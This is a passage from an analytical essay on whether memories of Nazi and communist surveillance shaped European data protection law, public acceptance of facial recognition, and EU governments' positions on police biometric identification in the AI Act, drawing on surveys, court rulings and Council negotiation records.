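The spread of computers explains the early laws better than memory does. It fits the date of Hesse's law and the reasons the judges gave in 1983. An official brochure for the 1987 census, *Volkszählung 87 Datenschutz bei der Volkszählung*, also gives the development of powerful computers as the reason for the move from older secrecy rules to data protection. Officials promoting a census had good reason to leave out the Nazis, so the brochure is weak evidence by itself. Computing explains the timing of these laws better than their strictness. Most rich countries bought computers at about the same time, yet the United States, which passed a privacy act for federal agencies in 1974, passed no general law for business.

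In 1973 Sweden passed the first national data protection law. Its authorities had computerised early, and the 1970 census had provoked a public argument about privacy. Sweden had no recent dictatorship and had escaped German occupation, so a country can pass such a law without remembering either. However, Sweden kept the personal identity number it had introduced in 1947, whereas West Germany refused to create one. Memory of dictatorship may have contributed to that difference, though Britons, who have no such memory, have also resisted a national identity register.

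Portugal and Spain provide better evidence that memory of dictatorship shaped privacy law. In 1976, two years after its dictatorship fell, Portugal adopted a constitution that limited the use of computers to process personal data and banned a single national number for citizens. Spain's 1978 constitution, adopted three years after Franco's death, also required limits on computing to protect privacy. The timing makes a reaction to dictatorship likely, but neither country passed a general data protection statute until the early 1990s. West Germany already had data protection commissioners and a constitutional court to which any citizen could complain. This contrast supports the claim that a remembered lesson has little effect on law until an institution applies it.

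### Whitman and personal honour

The American legal historian James Whitman (2004) argues in *The Two Western Cultures of Privacy* that continental privacy law grew out of much older ideas of personal honour and was not a reaction to fascism. Aristocrats had once been able to insist on respect and control how others saw them, and French and German law gradually extended that protection to everyone, a process he calls "leveling up". He contrasts this with the American idea of privacy, which he sees as chiefly freedom from the state. German history offers some support for his argument. In 1898 two photographers broke in to photograph the dead Otto von Bismarck, the former chancellor. His family won in court, and a 1907 statute gave people rights over their own image.

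Although honour explains protection against newspapers and photographers well, it is a poor explanation of the census judgment. Frohman argues that the ruling introduced into German constitutional law something close to what Whitman considers the American view of privacy as a limit on state intrusion. He is right about the court's main argument, which concerns demonstrations and citizens' initiatives much more than reputation. Garnett, in *Informational self-determination and the semantics of personality*, adds that the judges had to redefine earlier concepts of personality to reach their result. An older approach had protected intimate matters most strongly, but the judges reasoned that computers could make any detail significant by combining it with others.

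Whitman's account is also incomplete without the Basic Law. Before 1945, Germany's highest civil court had refused to recognise a general right of personality. Its West German successor recognised one in 1954, basing it on Articles 1 and 2 of the Basic Law. The first person to benefit, a lawyer for Hitler's former economics minister Hjalmar Schacht, had complained that a newspaper published his letter in altered form. Honour was an old legal idea, but it became a general right only under a constitution that responded to Nazism.

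### From German law to the AI Act

German officials helped spread these rules to the rest of Europe. Spiros Simitis, Hesse's data protection commissioner from 1975 to 1991, chaired the Council of Europe's committee of data protection experts and later advised the European Commission. The Commission also wanted to protect trade, because countries with strict laws could stop companies from sending personal data to countries without them. In 1989, for example, Italy had no data protection law, so the French regulator made Fiat promise by contract to protect employee records before its French branch could send them there. The Commission proposed common rules in 1990, and the EU adopted them as a directive in 1995. Italy then had to protect personal data because it belonged to the common market, regardless of what Italians remembered about Fascism.

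The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, had led the European Parliament's negotiations on it, three decades after his party led the second census boycott. BvD, an association of German data protection officers, regards the 1983 judgment as one of the origins of the GDPR's principles. This is fair, although BvD is likely to emphasise German influence. Other countries contributed too. The GDPR's most important rule for AI, which limits decisions made entirely by computer, goes back to a French law of 1978.

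The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, and the Act's limits on police use of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, rest on the EU's treaty power over data protection. The Act's preamble says that live identification may create a feeling of constant surveillance and discourage people from assembling. Germany's Constitutional Court made nearly the same argument about demonstrations in 1983. In 2010 it struck down a law on storing telephone and internet records, citing a threatening sense of being watched. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive that the German law had implemented, and also referred to a feeling of constant surveillance. German influence is likely, though the European judges could have reached this view independently.

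The GDPR makes it harder to detect how national memory affects AI policy. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, all 27 governments already applied the same data protection rules, and their officials had learned to argue in the same terms. Suppose Ireland, which had no dictatorship, and the Czech Republic, which had one, both asked for tighter limits on face recognition. Their written comments could look identical, even if the Czech officials were thinking of their own secret police and the Irish officials were simply applying EU principles that owe something to German judges. A government that didn't ask for tighter limits might have no strong memory of surveillance, or might think the GDPR already protected people well enough. Governments' positions are more informative where they tried to depart from the common standard, particularly on policing and national security, where they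 had kept more freedom to decide.

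## Do people who lived under secret police object more to surveillance?

Memory of dictatorship could influence a government through its voters, since people who lived under a secret police, or grew up hearing about one, might distrust facial recognition cameras and vote against politicians who want them. Surveys only partly support this. People who recall communist agents watching them do worry more about intelligence agencies today. But East Germans accept facial recognition about as readily as West Germans do, and trust in present-day authorities often predicts attitudes better than experience of past ones.

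### Facial recognition in four countries

Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021), in *Between security and convenience*, surveyed 6,633 internet users in China, Germany, Britain and the United States in August and September 2019. They excluded the 8 per cent who had never heard of facial recognition and asked the rest what they thought of it. The table shows some of the answers, in per cent.

| | China | Britain | United States | Germany |
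|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept facial recognition in general | 67 | 50 | 48 | 38 |
| Oppose it in general | 9 | 22 | 25 | 31 |
| Accept private use | 71 | 50 | 52 | 33 |
| Accept government use | 51 | 42 | 37 | 38 |
| Accept private companies managing it | 17 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Accept central government managing it | 60 | 47 | 35 | 37 |

The answers about facial recognition in general fit the usual story about German memory, but the answers about government use fit it much less well. If Germans were thinking of the Gestapo and the Stasi, they should have stood out most when asked about the state, but on that question they were level with Americans. They stood out on private use instead, and more than twice as many Germans would let the central government manage the technology as would let companies do so. Germans were also close to Americans in the World Values Survey, an international opinion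 study, where 26 per cent of Germans and 23 per cent of Americans firmly supported letting the government monitor public places by video. Americans may have their own reasons for distrusting the state, so Germans could have reached the same level because of their history, but nothing in these figures requires that explanation.

In every country, people who expected facial recognition to violate privacy were less likely to accept it. But Germans who expected it to increase surveillance were more likely to accept it, once the analysis allowed for their other views. Kostka and her co-authors had expected the opposite. Perhaps some Germans see surveillance as protection.

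The survey recruited people through mobile apps and websites and offered them small rewards, so its sample probably included too many people who like technology. Chinese respondents may also have hidden objections to facial recognition from a state that promotes it. A fifth of the Germans reported seeing facial recognition in streets or stations, but only one German station, Berlin Südkreuz, had tried it by then, so many of them were probably thinking of ordinary cameras.

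A follow-up by the same researchers, *Under big brother's watchful eye* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2023), looked directly at history. Awareness of a country's past surveillance affected how people saw facial recognition, but privacy concerns had the biggest influence in all four countries. People who trusted government institutions were more willing to accept the technology in public places. According to Biometric Update's *Study finds factors behind a society's acceptance of biometric surveillance*, German interviewees brought up the past, but one of them was unconcerned because the government "knows everything about me anyway". Someone who knows about the Stasi may see a camera as a return to that kind of surveillance, or as harmless by comparison.

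### East and West Germans

Comparing East and West Germans is a better test than comparing countries, because both have lived under the same constitution since 1990 but only East Germans lived under the Stasi. If that experience made people object to surveillance, easterners should accept facial recognition less. In the 2019 survey, 40 per cent of easterners accepted it, compared with 37 per cent of westerners. That difference means little, because the survey included only 172 people in the east outside Berlin, and even a random sample of that size could be wrong by about seven points in either direction.

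Strong opposition differed more, at 15 per cent in the west and 9 per cent in the east, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *The End of Anonymity?* (2020). Kostka commented there that many easterners hoped the technology would bring order and stability, rather than wanting never to see a surveillance state again. Income may be another reason, since westerners are richer on average and Germans with high incomes had 41 per cent lower odds of accepting facial recognition than those with low incomes. The eastern sample also included adults too young to remember the Stasi.

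Even so, the result is hard to square with the idea that victims of surveillance lead the resistance to it. Collective memory in Halbwachs's sense explains it better, because people can share a memory of events they did not live through. West Germans learned about the Stasi from newspapers, films and memorials, and remembered their own census boycotts. They may have kept a simple lesson about state surveillance that easterners, who lived under the Stasi, did not draw. This explanation is a guess, because the survey did not ask people where their views came from.

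### People who remember being watched

Region is a crude measure of experience with secret police. Ola Svenonius, Fredrika Björklund and colleagues asked about that experience directly, in a survey of 3,034 people in Estonia, Poland and Serbia. Ipsos carried out the survey in 2014 and 2015. Interviewers read out methods the secret services had used before 1989 or 1990 and asked respondents whether they recalled anyone using these methods on them.

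*Legacies of Surveillance in Central and Eastern Europe* (2018), a presentation of the results, says a legacy of surveillance exists only if people who experienced communist surveillance differ from everyone else in the sample and other factors cannot explain the difference. The researchers chose this strict definition to avoid assuming, as writers on eastern Europe often have, that communism left behind a type of person who distrusts institutions, relies on informal networks of friends and relatives, and values security above political rights. Critics of that assumption reply that people distrust institutions that work badly, whatever came before.

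In the survey, 36 per cent of those who recalled surveillance were highly worried about intelligence agencies today, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. Age, trust in institutions such as the police, and beliefs about corruption did not account for the difference.

This is the best evidence that personal experience has a lasting effect, but it has two weaknesses. First, the secret police did not choose their targets at random, and the dissidents they watched may already have been wary of the state. Second, people who fear intelligence agencies now may be quicker to conclude that they were watched in the past.

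According to the presentation, people can worry about surveillance and still accept the need for it, so worry does not amount to opposition. The former targets also felt more secure than other respondents and were slightly more enthusiastic about democracy, so the experience does not seem to have left them generally fearful. Nearly two-thirds of them did not report a high level of worry.

### The "surveillance survival paradox"

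Kalmus, Figueiras and Bolin (2025), in *The Surveillance Survival Paradox*, asked about tolerance of surveillance instead of worry, and got a different answer. In autumn 2020 they surveyed 3,221 internet users in Estonia, formerly under Soviet rule; Portugal, a right-wing dictatorship until 1974; and Sweden, a long-standing democracy. The study focused on two age groups, people born between 1946 and 1953, who came of age under those regimes, and people born between 1988 and 1995. They also interviewed 71 people from the same age groups.

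Sixty per cent of the older Estonians, 45 per cent of the older Portuguese and 18 per cent of the older Swedes knew or had heard of someone whom the authorities had kept from travelling, studying or taking a job because of that person's background or views. But such experiences did not predict tolerance of online surveillance, by the state or by companies, in any of the three countries. Older people, and people with trusting and obedient attitudes towards authority, were more tolerant of state surveillance.

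In the interviews, some older Estonians who had suffered most seemed the most relaxed about surveillance. A man the researchers call Artur, whom the Soviet authorities had banned from leaving the country for seven years, had no patience with people who "start whining that somebody knows my details". Another Estonian, Johanna, said she felt calm because she remembered how the state had watched people before and saw nothing like it now. Older Portuguese tended to associate surveillance with the political police and not with companies that tracked their customers, which they saw as only trying to sell something.

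Kalmus and her co-authors call this the surveillance survival paradox, in which people who survived a dangerous regime find a milder one easy to live with. This convincingly describes Artur and Johanna, but the survey does not support it as a general explanation. The paradox requires a positive link between experience and tolerance, and the survey found no link. Older Swedes were also more tolerant than younger Swedes, although they had not lived under such a regime. The researchers suggest that they may have been comparing their state with the neighbouring Soviet Union. That is possible, but if the theory can explain people with and without the experience equally well, it is very hard to test. Age and deference to authority are simpler explanations.

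The results of the two surveys are compatible, because a former target may worry about a secret service reading her messages and still let the police monitor the internet to prevent a terrorist attack. The surveys also defined experience of surveillance differently. The respondents in Estonia, Poland and Serbia recalled being under surveillance themselves, while Kalmus and her colleagues also included people who had only heard stories about others. If direct experience matters and hearsay does not, the broader measure would hide the effect.

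### Post-communist countries and ordinary cameras

Comparisons between countries support the memory explanation more. In 2016 the International Social Survey Programme asked people in 19 European countries about five government powers: tapping phones, video surveillance, monitoring the internet, and secretly collecting information on people at home and on people abroad. Support was below average for all five powers in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Slovenia, and for four of them in Croatia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania and Germany. It was above average for all five in Belgium, Britain, Denmark, Finland, France and Sweden.

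The pattern is clear but has several possible causes. People who thought that many politicians were corrupt were less willing than others in their own country to give the government these powers. If corruption is more visible in post-communist countries, their citizens may simply distrust today's politicians with their private information. Iceland and Switzerland, which have no communist past, were below average in their support for three of the powers, as was Russia. Belgium, Denmark and France had all lived under Nazi occupation, yet their citizens were among the most willing to accept state surveillance. Support also depended heavily on the type of surveillance. On average, about 68 per cent of people accepted video surveillance, but only about 34 per cent accepted monitoring of the internet.

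Slovaks in the international survey were less willing than the average European to let their government use surveillance cameras. This conflicts with the research that *Individual Experiences of Surveillance* (Kovanič, 2020) starts from, which claims that people in post-communist countries welcome cameras. According to that research, fear of crime replaced fear of the state in the 1990s, when the police grew weaker and newspapers began to report crimes that the communist press had kept quiet. People still condemned informers and secret agents, but they saw cameras as neutral, modern and Western.

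The 54 interviews from 2013 to 2015 that Kovanič analysed help explain how both could be true. Some people accepted cameras without reservation, often because they believed that anyone with nothing to hide had nothing to fear. One young woman wanted more of them where Roma lived. Others accepted cameras in the street but not near changing rooms, or wanted evidence that they worked. One of them had worked in a bar where fights broke out directly under a camera and the police never came. A third group objected outright, including a doctoral student who called cameras a "presumption of guilt". The objections Kovanič quotes concern privacy, fairness and whether the police do their job, and people in Sweden or Britain could have raised them too. None refers to the communist secret police.

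All the interviewees lived in Bratislava, and only six were over 40, so the interviews cannot show how common each view was. But they suggest that a person can want a camera outside her home and still doubt that the government deserves a general power to watch people.

### What the Stasi's informers did to trust

Surveys that compare people with different pasts cannot easily separate the effect of surveillance from the state's reasons for watching some people and not others. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) separates the two for East Germany, where the share of people in a county who spied for the Stasi in the 1980s ranged from 0.12 to 1.03 per cent. If trust is now lower where there were more informers, the informers may have reduced it, or the Stasi may have recruited more of them where people already distrusted the state.

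The solution depends on how the Stasi was organised. Its district offices decided for themselves how heavily to recruit, and a zealous district chief could fill his counties with informers. In most other matters the districts had no power to make policy and only carried out orders from Berlin. Two neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border could therefore have much in common except the density of informers. For such pairs, the researchers estimated an equation that in simplified form is

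Y = α + βS + controls + pair effect + error,

where Y is an outcome such as a person's trust in strangers and S is the density of informers in the county where that person lived in 1989. The pair effect absorbs everything that the two neighbouring counties share, so β depends only on differences between neighbours.

A county might still have had more informers for local reasons, such as stubborn opposition. To remove that influence, the researchers used only the part of each county's informer density that they could predict from the average of the other counties in the same district. That part reflects the district chief's policy rather than local conditions. The researchers also checked whether the counties had already differed before the Stasi existed. Within the pairs, informer density in the 1980s had no clear relation to voter turnout, unemployment or religion in the 1920s and 1930s.

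They found that Stasi surveillance did lasting harm to the people who lived under it, measured as much as two decades after the Stasi disappeared. An increase of one standard deviation in informer density, about 0.14 percentage points of the population, lowered trust in strangers by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It also lowered the probability that people intended to vote by 4.5 percentage points, reduced monthly income by 84 euros, and increased the time people spent unemployed.

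The design is much stronger than a simple comparison, but district borders add only a modest amount of variation in informer density. In the study's data, neighbouring counties differed by 0.149 percentage points on average when a district border ran between them, and by 0.121 when it did not. Another policy that changed at the same borders could also distort the result.

A later study casts some doubt on the effect on trust. In *Big Brother Watches You (Even When He's Dead)*, D'Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber (2022) used the same household survey and a similar comparison at district borders, but only for heads of households, and found no relation between informer density and trust. They instead found conformity among people from heavily watched counties, who were more likely to remember the Stasi spying on them, held more mainstream political views, were less inquisitive, and worried more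 about immigration and institutional change.

Neither study covered cameras, data or AI, and their findings suggest opposite predictions. *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (Kostka, 2023) found that people who distrust their government are more likely to reject facial recognition and contact-tracing apps. The Stasi should therefore have left behind more opponents of such technology if it destroyed trust in institutions, but fewer if it taught people to conform. The weaker opposition in eastern Germany fits conformity a little better, but this evidence is too limited to settle the question.

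### Present trust and inherited memory

Trust in present authorities is the most consistent predictor of acceptance of surveillance in this research. It raised acceptance of facial recognition in the four-country follow-up and tolerance of online surveillance in Estonia, Portugal and Sweden. Kostka put the share of "digital doubters" at about 30 per cent in Germany, 20 per cent in Britain and the United States, and up to 10 per cent in China. Distrust of government was one of the traits that distinguished them.

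Distrust of the state can itself be a result of history, however. Suppose a secret police destroyed a woman's trust in the state, and she now opposes cameras because of that distrust. A study that compares her only with people who trust the state equally little will find that her experience made no difference, although it caused her distrust. The strict definition of a legacy therefore misses any effect of history that works through trust. This makes it more impressive that the survey of Estonia, Poland and Serbia still found a legacy, and it makes the absence of one in other surveys less conclusive.

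But history does not permanently determine how much people trust the state. Estonia had one of the harshest surveillance regimes in Europe, and its government now runs an online data tracker that lets citizens see which organisations have used their data. Older Estonians who distinguish sharply between the Soviet state and the present one may be judging the present one on its record.

There is less evidence that people inherit a fear of surveillance from parents or grandparents. In Estonia, Portugal and Sweden, people born around 1990 tolerated state surveillance less than their elders did. The gap between generations was similar in all three countries, whereas inherited wariness should have set young Estonians and Portuguese apart from young Swedes. Most of the young people Kalmus and her colleagues interviewed saw no link between past regimes and today's data collection. As examples of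 surveillance states, they mentioned China or Belarus, and some cited Orwell or the television series *Black Mirror*, which are available to people in every country.

### Why governments may not follow opinion

Even a public with strong memories might not determine what its government does. Between a quarter and a third of respondents in each of the four countries neither accepted nor opposed facial recognition. Answers also change with the wording. Only 15 per cent of Germans accepted private companies managing the technology, but 58 per cent accepted partnerships between companies and the state. A minister could cite such figures in support of almost any policy, while police forces have definite aims and can press the government for them every year.

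Governments have also introduced surveillance without consulting the public. Slovak towns installed cameras with little public debate, helped by state money for fighting crime, so the doubts Kovanič recorded had no obvious way to affect the decision. In 2005, the Portuguese government announced video surveillance of public places and plans for a universal genetic database without involving ordinary citizens.

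Institutions can also be stricter than the public. In 2022 Portugal's data protection authority ordered telephone companies to stop keeping records of their customers' calls and locations, after the rule requiring those records was declared unconstitutional. The older Portuguese whom Kalmus and her colleagues interviewed saw little connection between the dictatorship and modern data collection, but the constitution adopted after the dictatorship fell still bound the authorities.

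Opinion may also have changed since these surveys. The four-country survey was done 19 months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, when few Europeans had knowingly encountered facial recognition outside a phone or an airport. It can indicate what Germans or Britons thought of the technology when it was new to them, but not what they wanted from the law governments later negotiated.

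## Did history predict government positions on police surveillance in the EU AI Act?

If memory of dictatorship affects what governments want from AI law, we would expect countries that remember a police state to have asked for tighter limits on police surveillance in the AI Act than the rest. The effect should be easiest to see in this area because cameras that pick out faces in a crowd resemble what people fear from a secret police, and because EU governments had kept more freedom over policing than over most other uses of personal data. Fifteen of the 27 member states have had a dictatorship since 1945: eleven formerly communist countries, Greece, Portugal, Spain, and Germany, whose eastern part was communist.

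The prediction was wrong for most of these countries. Germany asked for stricter limits than most of the EU, though less strict than its governing parties had promised. But the governments of many formerly communist countries sided with France, which led the campaign to give police and security services more freedom.

### What the governments were arguing about

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. In real-time identification, software compares live camera images with a database almost at once. In retrospective identification, the police search recordings or photographs some time after the event.

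The Commission's draft of April 2021 banned the police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions. According to heise's *AI Regulation*, the exceptions covered searching for crime victims and missing children, preventing an imminent terrorist attack, and identifying people who had committed serious crimes. Retrospective identification stayed legal as a high-risk use.

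Two other technologies were in dispute: emotion recognition, which infers a person's feelings from features such as the face or voice, and predictive policing, which estimates who is likely to commit a crime. Governments also disagreed about the law's scope. The Commission had excluded only military systems, and several governments wanted to exclude national security too.

### Germany's promise and its written comments

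The Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats, who took office in Germany in December 2021, had promised a ban in their coalition agreement. In one sentence, they demanded that EU law rule out "biometric recognition in public spaces". In another, which Basic Thinking's *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023) quotes, they rejected biometric capture for surveillance and promised a right to anonymity in public. Neither sentence made an exception for recordings.

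At first, officials stayed close to this. In March 2022 Christian Meyer-Seitz of the justice ministry told a Bundestag committee that Germany would not use remote biometric identification, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022) reported. He said the EU draft would allow it for some purposes, but only where national law authorised it. In September the ministries were still negotiating with one another. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) reproduces comments in which Germany reserved its position on biometrics because "final discussions are still ongoing".

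The German government finally gave its view on 8 November 2022. It wanted to ban real-time identification in public, but insisted that EU law must not rule out retrospective identification, for example when the police evaluate evidence. It was stricter on other technologies. According to Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU's AI Act, biometrics use*, the government wanted to stop authorities from using lie detectors and emotion recognition, and to ban AI that replaces a judge's assessment of whether someone will offend or reoffend. It also opposed AI that monitors employees' performance. *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence* adds that the government wanted to ban automated scoring of debtors and social housing applicants.

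The Council's general approach contained little of this. It even widened the exceptions for real-time identification, so that officers could use it on people who refused to identify themselves during a check, and it did not count prisons and border control areas as public places. Germany voted for it anyway. In three short paragraphs for the minutes, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022), the government supported the text, saw "some need for improvements", and referred to its November comments without mentioning biometrics.

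Germany's position is only weak evidence that history shaped its policy, because the government offered to give up real-time identification but not retrospective identification. German police had hardly used the real-time technology outside the trial at Berlin Südkreuz station, so a ban would have changed little for them. They used retrospective identification routinely. The Federal Criminal Police Office kept a database with the facial images of 3.6 million people, and investigators could compare pictures of unknown suspects with it, as they did after New Year's Eve in Berlin.

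Digitalcourage, the civil rights group that published the November comments, accused the government of breaking its promise. Germany's federal government denied this in an answer to parliament in August 2023 (Bundesregierung, 2023). It argued that the coalition agreement rejected biometric capture only "for surveillance purposes", and that any police use in Germany would still need a legal basis compatible with the constitution. This was a poor defence because the government ignored the other sentence in the agreement, which it had quoted to parliament a year earlier as the basis of its negotiating position (Bundesregierung, 2022).

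### Ministries with the same past and different aims

The economy ministry under Robert Habeck, a Green, and the justice ministry under Marco Buschmann, a Free Democrat, jointly led the German negotiations. AlgorithmWatch's *The Council's General Approach on the AI Act provides for wide-ranging exemptions* (2022) reports that the interior ministry, under the Social Democrat Nancy Faeser, pressed to soften the German position. It had reportedly asked for looser limits on biometric identification and more exemptions for police, migration and border authorities. The account relies on anonymous sources in government and parliament, and AlgorithmWatch is a campaign group that wanted a ban, but it is plausible because the interior ministry is responsible for the federal police.

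The disagreement also divided Social Democrats according to their jobs. The party's parliamentary group, the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, says it pushed early on for far-reaching bans on biometric surveillance, while a minister from the same party was apparently resisting them.

These ministers and members of parliament shared Germany's past, so that past cannot explain why they disagreed. It might still explain why there was a strict promise to weaken. If so, we might expect some mention of the Gestapo, the Stasi or the 1983 census ruling. None of these appears in the promise, the statement for the minutes or the government's reply about its broken promise. In 2022 the opposition asked the government which European values mattered most for the AI Act, which gave it a chance to cite history. The government pointed to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Habeck and Buschmann spoke of innovation,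 risk and fundamental rights when they welcomed the final deal in February 2024, in remarks reprinted in Silicon Saxony's *Framework for artificial intelligence in the EU in place* (2024).

The lack of references to history in these documents is limited evidence that it had no influence. Officials commented on the draft in a table with one column for new wording and another for brief remarks, which left little room for history. The coalition agreement's right to anonymity in public also resembles the constitutional court's argument about demonstrations in the 1983 census ruling, so a lawyer in the justice ministry could defend that right from case law without thinking about a dictatorship. Memory of dictatorship may therefore have influenced the coalition agreement through German constitutional law, but the documents cannot confirm this.

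### France and the security exclusion

France, by contrast, wanted security and defence excluded from the Act. In *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), journalists at the cross-border reporting group Investigate Europe, drew on interviews with participants and more than 100 documents from meetings of Coreper, the ambassadors' committee. According to the minutes, the French representative insisted on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion "must be maintained at all costs".

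A year later, in a paper of 24 November 2023, France wanted the police to be able to search for people by signs of religious belief or political opinion, "such as the wearing of a badge or accessory", if those people were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. France also wanted to let the police use real-time identification for more crimes.

France had its own police state under the German occupation. The Paris police used a card index of Jews to arrest them, and from 1942 the occupiers made Jews in the northern zone wear a yellow star. French officials thinking of that period would probably not have chosen a badge as their example. Their proposal covered only suspected extremists, so it was not comparable to Nazi persecution, but nothing in it suggests that the occupation influenced their thinking. In French bioethics, by contrast, politicians and campaigners readily refer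 to eugenics. The French seem to apply the memory of Nazi rule much more to medicine than to policing.

France was also expanding surveillance at home. In May 2023 its constitutional court approved AI video surveillance for the 2024 Paris Olympics, the first measure of its kind in the EU. The law allowed software to look for events such as crowd surges and abandoned luggage, but prohibited facial recognition. The law is therefore evidence that the government wanted AI in policing, but not necessarily that it wanted to identify people in the street.

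### The formerly communist governments

At a later meeting, eight governments supported the French position on national security. Five were from formerly communist countries (Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Lithuania and Romania), and the other three were Finland, Italy and Sweden. In late November 2023, Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary and Latvia joined France, Italy and Cyprus in asking for a longer list of crimes for which police could use real-time identification.

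Asking for more crimes on the list is better evidence of a government's position on police surveillance than supporting the French exclusion. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so a government could support the exclusion simply to keep the EU from regulating its intelligence services. Ambassadors who asked for more crimes wanted their police to be able to identify people in public more often.

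These governments do not appear to have been following public opinion. In the 2016 International Social Survey, Czechs, Hungarians, Latvians and Lithuanians were less willing than the average European to accept state surveillance. The survey did not ask about facial recognition, but its results weaken the argument that formerly communist governments tolerated surveillance because their voters did.

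Historical memory could still explain these countries' positions if they drew a different lesson from communism. Estonians, Latvians and Lithuanians remember a secret police that answered to Moscow, and may have concluded that a small country needs strong security services of its own, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. This reading is reasonable, but the published extracts from the minutes contain no such argument. Without separate evidence that these countries drew this lesson, memory would explain support for surveillance as easily as opposition to it.

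Slovakia shows how hard it is to assign a country one position. In late 2021, Biometric Update's *Incoming German gov backs EU ban on AI public facial recognition* reported that Slovakia and Belgium favoured such a ban. Two years later, Slovakia's ambassador criticised extending the ban on emotion recognition to the police. These positions concern different technologies and do not contradict each other, but Slovakia had also changed its government in October 2023, so any shift could reflect that change rather than the country's history.

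### Positions and histories compared

The table lists the governments that Maggiore and colleagues name, sorted by what they asked for and whether their country has had a dictatorship since 1945.

| Request | Dictatorship since 1945 | No dictatorship since 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude national security from the Act | Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Hungary, Lithuania, Romania | Finland, France, Italy, Sweden |
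| Allow real-time identification for more crimes | Bulgaria, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia | Cyprus, France, Italy |
| Avoid a wider ban on emotion recognition that would cover the police | Portugal, Slovakia | Denmark, Netherlands |
| Avoid a complete ban on predictive policing | Czech Republic, Spain | Finland, Ireland |

Fifteen of the 27 member states (56 per cent) have a dictatorship in their recent past. These countries make up five of the nine governments behind the security exclusion (also 56 per cent), five of the eight that wanted more crimes on the list, and half of those behind each of the other two requests. If memory had made governments more cautious, these shares should have been well below 56 per cent. Counting older regimes would not improve the prediction, because Fascist Italy and occupied France would then join this group.

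Portugal's ambassador resisted a ban on police emotion recognition, even though the country's post-dictatorship constitution places limits on computer files.

Gaps in the minutes limit these conclusions. An ambassador who was content with a draft had little reason to speak, so silence could mean agreement or indifference. Croatia, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland and Slovenia do not appear, and Poland's absence matters because it is by far the largest of the formerly communist members. The journalists were also investigating how governments had weakened the law, so they had more reason to quote an ambassador who asked for exceptions than one who opposed them. Some formerly communist governments may have argued for strict limits without any public record of it.

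Austria's objections are easier to document. When the Council adopted the Act in May 2024, Austria attached a statement, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Entwurf einer Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates zur Festlegung harmonisierter* (2024). Austria called the police exceptions for real-time identification too broad and said the Act should also have banned retrospective identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which sorts people by traits such as religion or ethnicity. This went further than Germany's position. Austria had been part of the Nazi state, so its objections could support the memory explanation, but in the statement it gave legal reasons about data protection and proportionality and did not mention the past. Austria had also voted for the general approach in 2022, and it questioned whether a law about markets should regulate policing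 at all.

### Did members of the European Parliament cite the past?

The Parliament wanted stricter rules than almost any government. Its June 2023 position would have banned all real-time identification in public places and required a judge's permission to search recorded video. It would also have banned most emotion recognition, and sorting people by sensitive traits unless they consented.

Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States* describes an event where several members working on the law explained their reasons. Breyer, a German member from the Pirate Party, argued that people who constantly feel watched cannot freely stand up for their rights. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, warned against following "authoritarian regimes such as China, Iran and Russia", and added that some EU governments were already working against democratic principles. None of the quoted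 speakers mentioned the Stasi, the Gestapo or any other police force from Europe's past. They warned about present-day dictatorships, which people in any country can do regardless of their own history.

Four of the five speakers whom Breyer quotes were German, and they came from four different parties. This may be because German politicians cared unusually strongly about the issue, or only because a German politician wrote the press release. Hahn herself said that only Germany opposed biometric surveillance in the Council, and she gave a less historical reason for it: "because it is in the government agreement".

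Party seems to have mattered more than nationality in the Parliament. The negotiators at the event came from the Social Democrats, Greens, liberals and the Left. Biometric Update's *EU pols divided on AI Act as deadline nears* lists the centre-right European People's Party among the groups with doubts about some of the bans. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Social Democrat, also spoke at the event, but his country's government later asked for more exceptions.

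The two lead negotiators do not fit the prediction either. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, held out for the bans. According to Henning's *The Member States' Wish List*, Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, seems to have supported the governments' demands for a time. Romania had a secret police more recently than Italy did, but Tudorache had also been Romania's interior minister.

### What Article 5 bans and permits

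The final talks began on 6 December 2023. Negotiators first dealt with a dispute over general-purpose models, then turned to the bans in Article 5. One official recalled that the discussion of the bans started at six in the morning, after a night without sleep. The table shows the rules that the EU adopted in 2024 for technologies relevant to policing.

| Technology | What the Act bans | What the police may still do |
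|---|---|---|
| Real-time identification | Police use in public places, in general | Search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; find suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime |
| Retrospective identification | Nothing under Article 5, but other rules forbid untargeted police searches | Search recordings for a suspect or convicted offender, under the rules for high-risk systems |
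| Emotion recognition | Use at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Use it under the rules for high-risk systems |
| Predictive policing | Predicting that someone will offend solely from a profile or personality traits | Use software to support a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime |
| Biometric categorisation | Deducing race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Label, filter or categorise biometric data that they hold lawfully |
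| Facial recognition databases | Building them by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras | Build databases from other lawful sources |

Article 5 also bans harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people and social scoring, which means ranking people by their behaviour and treating those who rank low worse.

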